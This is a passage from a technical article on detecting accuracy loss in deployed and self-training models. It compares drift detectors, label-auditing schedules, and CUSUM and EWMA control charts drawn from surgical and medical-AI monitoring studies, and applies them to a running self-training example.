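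| Method | Share of changes detected | Labels used | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHT-CU | 100% | 31% | 85% |
| DDM | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| HHT-AG | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| No monitoring or updating | 0% | 0% | 57% |

HHT-CU did better than DDM while using less than a third of the labels. HHT-AG never gave a first-layer alarm, so it requested no labels and did the same as doing nothing. The same happened to both versions on the eighth synthetic dataset, 4CR, where the inputs keep the same distribution and only the right answers change. Methods that used every label detected these changes easily. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and conclude that reliable detection in such cases requires enough true labels.

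In their analysis, the second layer can reject a false alarm, but it runs only when the first layer signals a change, so the whole method misses at least as many changes as the first layer does. A first layer that signals too readily saves little labeling. On one synthetic dataset, HHT-AG requested labels for 97% of the data.

Self-training is closer to 4CR than to USENET1 when the mix of questions stays the same and the model's answers get worse. HHT-CU's first layer also responds only to rising uncertainty. A model that trains on its own wrong majority answers, as in the first section's example, would look more certain, so HHT-CU would raise no alarm.

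### Periodic querying and MLDemon

In *MLDemon*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) combine unlabelled data with a small number of labels bought on demand. Their policy keeps a running estimate of a deployed model's accuracy and decides, within a budget, when to pay an expert to check it. According to the survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), they tested it on eight realistic data streams. They report that it outperformed existing approaches.

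*MLDemon* (2021), a preprint, compares its policy with two simpler ones. Periodic querying requests a batch of labels at fixed intervals, regardless of the data. Request-and-Reverify requests labels only when a label-free signal crosses a threshold. Periodic querying and MLDemon both have worst-case guarantees on their error. Request-and-Reverify has no useful worst-case guarantee, because accuracy can change while the signal stays below the threshold.

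The proof matters more to a developer than average performance on data streams, because the worst case is plausible in a self-training loop. It also means that any policy guaranteed to hold up when the signal misses a loss must keep collecting some labels while the signal is silent.

Periodic audits can offer a guarantee because they limit the age of the latest accuracy estimate. Suppose accuracy in the running example can fall by at most 1 point a round. With an audit every third round, the latest estimate is never more than two rounds old, so it is at most 2 points too high, apart from sampling error. With audits only on a trigger, the latest estimate may be eleven rounds old and 11 points too high.

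### Choosing which answers to label

A developer can also keep the number of labels fixed and vary which answers get them. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) does this for models that predict a number, when the predictions go wrong in only a small part of the input space. Its method, PASS, gives some of each step's labels to inputs close to those with large past errors and the rest to regions that have gone longest without a label. Two one-sided EWMA charts with a weight of 0.2 then track the average of the largest errors and their spread, respectively.

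The trigger here is based on labels, and every step collects the same number of them, so auditing continues even when a label-free signal shows no change.

In simulations with 20 labels a step and a change in 1% of the input space, PASS had a mean detection delay about 39% shorter than random sampling, with both set for an ARL of 200. It was still slow to detect small changes. On one test function, with 20% of the labels going to neglected regions, the mean delay was 18 steps for a shift of three standard deviations and 120 steps for a shift of one standard deviation. At 20 labels a step, 120 steps take 2,400 labels, twice the budget in the running example.

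Pyeon and colleagues also applied PASS to British electricity prices, using a model of prices in 2020, a stable year, and data from the 2022 energy crisis. With labels for 8 of the 48 half-hour periods each day, PASS gave alarms around 9 March and in August, much like a chart that used all 48. Random sampling with 8 labels a day missed the March change. This is only one price history, and because nobody knows when the model began to fail, the results can only be compared with the chart that used all 48 labels.

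The paper proves that the exploration rule can't neglect any region for good, since a region's chance of acceptance rises the longer it goes unvisited. This is a long-run guarantee. The paper's simplest test function had 400 regions, and a region is certain to be accepted when proposed only after 400 steps without a visit.

In a self-training loop, the regions could be types of question. Suppose there are ten equally common types and the 3-point loss falls entirely on one of them, whose accuracy drops from 90% to 60%. A random audit of 100 labels has about ten from that type, with about four errors instead of the one expected at the baseline accuracy, which is enough to raise suspicion. If the next audit gives that type 50 labels, it should find about 20 errors instead of five, a gap of seven standard errors. A CUSUM on random audits would take about ten rounds to detect the same loss. Concentrating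 the labels on one type has no advantage if the loss is spread evenly over all types.

Targeted audits need their own alarm limits, because an audit that favours types with many past errors will find more errors than a random one, even if nothing has changed. Pyeon and colleagues set their limit from 1,000 simulations of the same sampling rule on the 2020 data.

### When the trigger carries no information

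Suppose a developer replaces the fixed schedule with an audit of 300 labels whenever a label-free signal gives an alarm. If the signal is unrelated to accuracy and gives an alarm at random in one round out of three, the loop has four audits on average, the same as with an audit every third round. But the average wait for the first audit after a loss begins is three rounds instead of two, and a loss that starts in round 7 goes unaudited in 9% of loops. The number of labels needed is also less predictable, because 37% of loops would trigger a fifth audit, which the 1,200 labels can't cover.

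A signal that moves the wrong way does more harm. Suppose the trigger raises an alarm when self-agreement falls, but self-agreement rises once the model starts to learn from its own mistakes. If the chance of an alarm drops from one in three to one in twenty per round, about three quarters of loops that lose accuracy in round 7 will not be audited afterwards. The developer would see few alarms and many unused labels, just as in a loop with no accuracy loss.

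An oversensitive signal uses up the label budget early. If it gives an alarm in each of the first four rounds, no labels remain for the other eight.

A trigger that responds to unusual changes in either direction would avoid the simplest of these failures. But it needs a record of how the signal behaves in healthy loops, and Kakati's two-sided charts missed most declines even with such a record.

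### A minimum of scheduled audits

Some of the labels can be reserved for audits that run on a fixed schedule, whatever the signal does. Suppose an audit every third round uses 150 labels, for a total of 600, and the other 600 are held until the trigger fires. If it never fires, the scheduled audits alone will detect a step loss that starts in round 1 in somewhat under half of loops, compared with 78% if all 1,200 labels had gone to scheduled audits. The next scheduled audit would still almost certainly detect a collapse of 20 points, because it would find about 45 errors instead of the 15 expected at baseline accuracy.

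If the trigger responds in the first round of the loss, the developer can use the 600 reserved labels at once in a single audit, which has about an even chance of detecting the 3-point loss in that round. The every-round CUSUM takes about ten rounds on average. A working trigger therefore saves a lot of time, but a failed one reduces the chance of detection by roughly a third.

The scheduled audits are also the only way to find out which kind of trigger the developer has. Audits that follow alarms show how often an alarm is false, but measuring how often a loss occurs without an alarm requires labels from rounds in which the signal raised none. A single loop has too few such rounds to judge a signal, so the developer would need to record the result of each scheduled audit and the signal's value at the time, over many loops. Until that record exists, the scheduled audits should be large enough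 to detect any loss the developer is unwilling to miss, and only the remaining labels should depend on the trigger.

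## Records from hospitals and deployed models

A control chart needs a stream of outcomes that somebody has judged right or wrong. Surgery routinely produces one, because the hospital learns within weeks whether each patient survived. Users of a deployed model can build one by comparing its outputs with what later proves true. Statisticians have run CUSUM and EWMA charts on such streams, but almost always on old records or simulated changes.

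In an early case, newborns died after operations to swap two wrongly connected arteries. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, cite a finding by de Leval and colleagues that a CUSUM would have revealed the run of deaths sooner. They also warn that the plain chart is unsuitable for live monitoring across all types of patient and operation.

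### Surgical deaths and patients of unequal risk

A plain CUSUM gives every death the same weight, so a surgeon who takes the sickest patients can appear to perform poorly. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adjusts the scores for each patient's risk before the operation. Its data covered 6,994 heart operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days.

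They used the 2,218 operations of the first two years to relate the chance of death, p, to the Parsonnet score, a standard measure that combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The fitted formula is ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077 × score. (The paper prints the slope as 0.77, but its own risk figures require 0.077.)

The chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, p/(1 − p), for every patient. The log-likelihood score is then −ln(1 + p) if the patient survives and ln 2 − ln(1 + p) if the patient dies. Every operation therefore lowers the total by an amount that grows with the patient's risk, and a death adds a further 0.69.

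| Parsonnet score | Predicted risk of death | Score if the patient survives | Score if the patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | −0.024 | +0.67 |
| 50 | 54% | −0.43 | +0.26 |

Nobody formally monitored the centre in those years, so the charts are retrospective and start in 1994. Steiner and colleagues ran one chart for worsening and one for improvement, with and without the risk adjustment. For an experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart gave an alarm for rising deaths just before the end of 1994. For the trainee surgeons, whose patients had a death rate of only 2.5%, it gave an alarm for improvement around March 1995. Both alarms disappeared after the adjustment. The trainees had operated on easier cases, and consultants had taken over any operation that ran into serious trouble. Any deaths in those operations counted against the consultants.

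With no change in performance, each adjusted chart has an ARL of about 9,600 patients, or more than nine years of operations at this centre. If the odds of death double, the mean delay is 215 patients, or about eleven weeks. A CUSUM of actual minus predicted deaths, designed for the same ARL, has a mean delay of 485 patients. These figures come from a Markov-chain calculation, and the replay showed no real deterioration to test them on. A doubling of the odds is also a large change. In the running example, doubling the odds of an error would lower accuracy from 90% to 82%.

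Woodall and Steiner say in *Debate* that surgeons and hospitals widely use the variable life-adjusted display, which plots the difference between predicted and actual deaths case by case. In their simulations, the risk-adjusted CUSUM performs much better than the display. Steiner and colleagues object that the display has no limit to show how large a deviation should cause concern.

#### Keeping the baseline fixed

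Poloniecki and colleagues' chart compares the most recent operations, enough to expect 16 deaths, with all earlier ones. Steiner and colleagues point out that a baseline that keeps updating can absorb small gradual changes. When accuracy falls gradually in the running example, its average to date falls half as fast, so a chart that uses that average as its baseline would show about half the true loss.

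Steiner and colleagues keep the baseline fixed until the chart for improvement gives an alarm, then re-estimate it. Developers who use self-training could use the same rule to decide when accuracy has risen enough to justify a new reference model.

### Adjusting for questions that get harder

When a model writes its own questions in a self-training loop, question difficulty can take the place of patient risk. Suppose a healthy model gets 5% of easy questions wrong and 25% of hard ones. An audit of 100 questions, 25 of them hard, then has ten errors on average, which is the usual 90% accuracy baseline. Suppose also that each round has ten more hard questions than the last.

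The 3-point step loss multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.34. A chart designed for that change, scaled so that each error counts as one, subtracts 0.058 for every easy question and 0.279 for every hard one. The table compares it with the CUSUM in accuracy points, which subtracts 11.5 regardless of how hard the questions are. In this comparison, the model has not changed, and each audit finds exactly the expected number of errors.

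| Round | Hard questions in 100 | Errors | CUSUM, fixed baseline | Subtracted for difficulty | CUSUM, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 12 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 14 | 3 | 15.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 55 | 16 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 | 18 | 14 | 20.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 75 | 20 | 22.5 | 22.4 | 0 |

With a limit of 12 points, the fixed-baseline chart gives a false alarm in round 5. If the odds of error rise by a factor of 1.34 from round 4, the model makes about 20, 22.4 and 24.9 errors in rounds 4 to 6, and the adjusted total climbs to 2.1, 4.3 and 6.8. The guarantee of e^h rounds between false alarms still holds because each score is a log-likelihood ratio.

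The difficulty estimate must not come from the model under test. Suppose the developer counts a question as hard when the current model's answers disagree, and a loss of accuracy causes disagreement on ten more questions in each hundred. The chart would then subtract another 2.2 errors, hiding most of the three extra errors that the loss caused. Steiner and colleagues describe the same weakness in surgery. The Parsonnet score deliberately omits lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, because surgeons judge these themselves and could, knowingly or not, inflate the risk until they always seemed to do better than predicted.

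Measuring difficulty with a frozen model, an outside model or a count of the steps in each problem would avoid this. The developer would still need labels to convert the difficulty measure into an error rate. The surgical formula was based on 143 deaths, and finding as many errors in a model with a 10% error rate would take about 1,430 labels, more than the whole budget. An existing set of labelled questions could supply the labels, but only if it includes questions as hard as those in the last rounds.

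### Simulated changes in medical AI

Researchers at three universities and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, tested the two-sided CUSUM on AI performance. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, ran three tests of 1,000 simulated runs each, with one measurement a day and a sudden change on a known day:

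- a normally distributed performance figure whose mean falls from 0.86 to 0.83;
- a small neural network whose AUC, a measure of how well it separates two classes, falls by the same amount when its inputs change;
- a breast-cancer detection model whose mammograms pass through a noise-removing filter from day 61.

The table gives some of the results. The allowance and the limit are in standard deviations of the daily figure.

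| Test | Allowance | Limit | Mean delay (days) | Mean days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 0.6 | 4 | 26.5 | 404 |
| Normal data | 0.6 | 5 | 37.2 | 1,251 |
| Normal data | 1 | 4 | 184 | 8,197 |
| Network's AUC | 0.6 | 4 | 25.7 | 468 |
| Network's AUC | 0.6 | 5 | 39.4 | 474 |
| Mammograms | 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| Mammograms | 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |

The fall of 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, so the usual allowance would be half of that, 0.3. Prathapan and colleagues tried only 0.6 and 1. With an allowance of 0.6, the total has no upward trend after the fall and reaches the limit by chance. In a calculation that assumes normally distributed data, an allowance of 0.3 and a higher limit would cut the delay from about 26 days to 22 with a similar rate of false alarms.

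Raising the limit from 4 to 5 tripled the time between false alarms for normal data but hardly changed it for the network's AUC. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Because a limit calculated for normal data may not give the expected false-alarm rate, a developer should check the rate on data from the actual metric.

The mammogram test comes closest to hospital use. It used real images, a strong published model and 100 examinations a day. The filter raised specificity, the share of cancer-free patients whom the model correctly cleared, from 83.7% to 87.6%. The change was about 1.6 standard deviations, so detection took only three or four days. All the patients were free of cancer, so the test couldn't show whether the filter also made the model miss more cancers.

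Each run drew 12,000 examinations from the same set of 12,800, in a new random order. The test therefore leaves out differences between days, such as a new scanner or a new group of patients, which would add false alarms in a clinic. Prathapan and colleagues say that a clinic would first need a period of stable performance to estimate the baseline and its variability.

### A chart for predicted probabilities

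A model is calibrated if events it rates 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can drift while other measures hold steady. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates.

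*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) generalises Steiner and colleagues' surgical chart to detect changes in calibration. The original chart tests for a constant change in the odds, and the new one can also test whether predictions have become too extreme or not extreme enough. One setting assumes that events predicted at 90% now happen only 75% of the time. The chart then adds ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.18 to its running sum when such an event happens and ln(0.25/0.10) = +0.92 when it doesn't.

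This setting could suit self-training, where a model that learns from its own wrong majority answers becomes more confident as it becomes less accurate. The developer would use self-agreement, corrected on labelled data, as the predicted probability and take the outcomes from the audit. But if the model's accuracy and confidence fell together, it would stay calibrated, and this chart would not detect the loss.

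#### Limits that change with every step

The chart's limits are dynamic, meaning that the user recalculates them at every step from the predictions made at that step:

1. Simulate several thousand sets of outcomes on the assumption that the predictions are right.
2. Use each set to update one of several thousand simulated CUSUMs, which continue from simulated values that were below the limit at the previous step.
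3. Set the new limit so that a chosen share of the simulated CUSUMs, α, lies above it.

The chance of a false alarm is then about α at every step, however the mix of easy and hard cases changes. In the running example, α = 0.25% would give a 3% chance of a false alarm over 12 rounds. The limit in round 1 would be just under 8.5 accuracy points, so 20 errors would trigger an alarm, whereas a fixed limit of 12 points needs 24 errors. A loss present from the start would therefore trigger an alarm sooner. Later limits would settle slightly above 12 points.

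In simulations with α = 0.5%, the ARL was between 205 and 234 steps while the predictions were calibrated, close to the intended 200. After the predictions lost calibration, it fell to between 28 and 43 steps with one outcome per step, and to between 16 and 20 with three. Franck and colleagues designed each of these charts to detect the distortion that actually occurred.

#### Birds and aeroplanes

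Their replay used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any aeroplanes or birds, corrected its probabilities, and then fed it test images one at a time. With α at one in 100,000, the chart gave no alarm over 8,000 images of familiar types, then gave one after 47 images of aeroplanes and birds.

Every image after the change was of a new type. Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay if new types appear only occasionally. If new types were rare enough, the familiar images could lower the running total faster than the new ones raised it, and any alarm would come by chance. Detection also depended on the choice of distortion. Of four charts, each set for a different distortion, two detected the change.

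### Limits that allow for an uncertain baseline

The dynamic limits assume that the baseline predictions are right, but any baseline has some error. Steiner and colleagues checked the effect of this error by refitting the risk formula to 1,000 resamples of their 2,218 early operations. The trainees' chart stayed within its limits even in unfavourable cases. For the experienced surgeon, the 95th percentile of the charts briefly crossed the upper limit in mid-1995, so the replay is less conclusive for that surgeon.

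Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, build this uncertainty into the control limit. Their chart monitors the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answers. For each new labelled case, it records how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that case better. These adjustments average close to zero while the relation holds and tend in one direction after it changes, and an EWMA of them detects the shift.

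To set the limit, Wu and Apley draw a random sample of the training data with replacement and fit the model again. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the cases, which stand in for future data. Repeating this many times gives the range of values the EWMA takes when nothing has changed, including variation from an imperfect model. The small number of left-out cases exaggerates the variation, so Wu and Apley derive a correction. With 2,000 training cases and an EWMA weight of 0.01, the uncorrected variance would be about 25% too large.

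The tests used only simulated data. In the first example, the intended false-alarm rate was one in 1,000 observations. The bootstrapped limit gave a rate close to that, while the limit from an earlier method, published in 2023, gave false alarms more than 60 times as often. In a typical run, the new chart gave its alarm 57 observations after a small change.

Allowing for error in the baseline estimate widens the control limit more in a short self-training loop. In Wu and Apley's example, baseline error adds about 10% to the variance of the EWMA. If a self-training developer uses 400 labels for the baseline and 67 for each of 12 audits, with an EWMA weight of 0.2, baseline error more than doubles the variance by round 12. The limit then has to be about 50% wider, which puts it roughly 5.5 points below the baseline, so the chart would rarely detect the 3-point loss.

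### A bound on false alarms over a model's lifetime

A chart with a fixed chance of a false alarm at each step will eventually give one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) instead limits the chance of any false alarm over a model's whole planned life. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 1 point of accuracy, and the method gives an alarm when the measured accuracy, smoothed over time, differs from the baseline by more than the tolerance plus a margin for noise.

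Heinrichs proves that the chance of any false alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%, in the limit of many measurements per period. The proof allows successive measurements to be correlated but assumes that accuracy changes smoothly.

The simulations had five periods with at least 40 measurements each. When accuracy was constant and each period had 40 measurements, repeated ordinary t-tests gave at least one false alarm in about 80% of runs, while Heinrichs's main method and two CUSUM charts did so in less than 5%. The CUSUM charts did best when the tolerance was zero, but they cannot be set to tolerate a loss. The smallest simulation had 200 accuracy measurements and the running example has 12, so the 5% limit on false alarms may not hold in so short a loop. Heinrichs's method also gives alarms for improvements, which a training loop is supposed to produce.

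### Deployed models and training loops

The surgical replays and simulations show that a CUSUM can run on real right-or-wrong outcomes, handle cases of unequal difficulty, and detect a large change within tens of outcomes or a moderate one within hundreds. They provide much less evidence about training loops, partly because their records are so long. The surgical baseline alone took 2,218 operations, nearly twice the running example's budget for all 12 rounds. In the mammogram test, 6,000 examinations came before the change.

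The surgical CUSUM can also use every operation without extra data collection, because the hospital records deaths whether or not anybody draws a chart. However, each result takes 30 days to reach the chart. This centre performed about 80 operations in that time, which adds to the delay of 215 patients.

A deployed model usually stays the same while conditions around it change. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, where models predicting deaths stayed effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. A training loop can lose far more accuracy in a single round, as R-Zero's labels did, and its questions may change in the same round as the model. After an alarm in a hospital, people look for changes in the patients, equipment or staff. In a training loop, the most likely cause is the training itself, and the next round may repeat the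 problem.

Of these tests, Heinrichs's simulation came closest to a self-training loop. It retrained a small neural network at each of 2,000 steps. The network's accuracy rose slightly when one class became much more common and fell when the classes became harder to tell apart. The monitoring methods detected the fall. But the network learned from 100 correctly labelled examples at every step, so its own mistakes never entered its training data.
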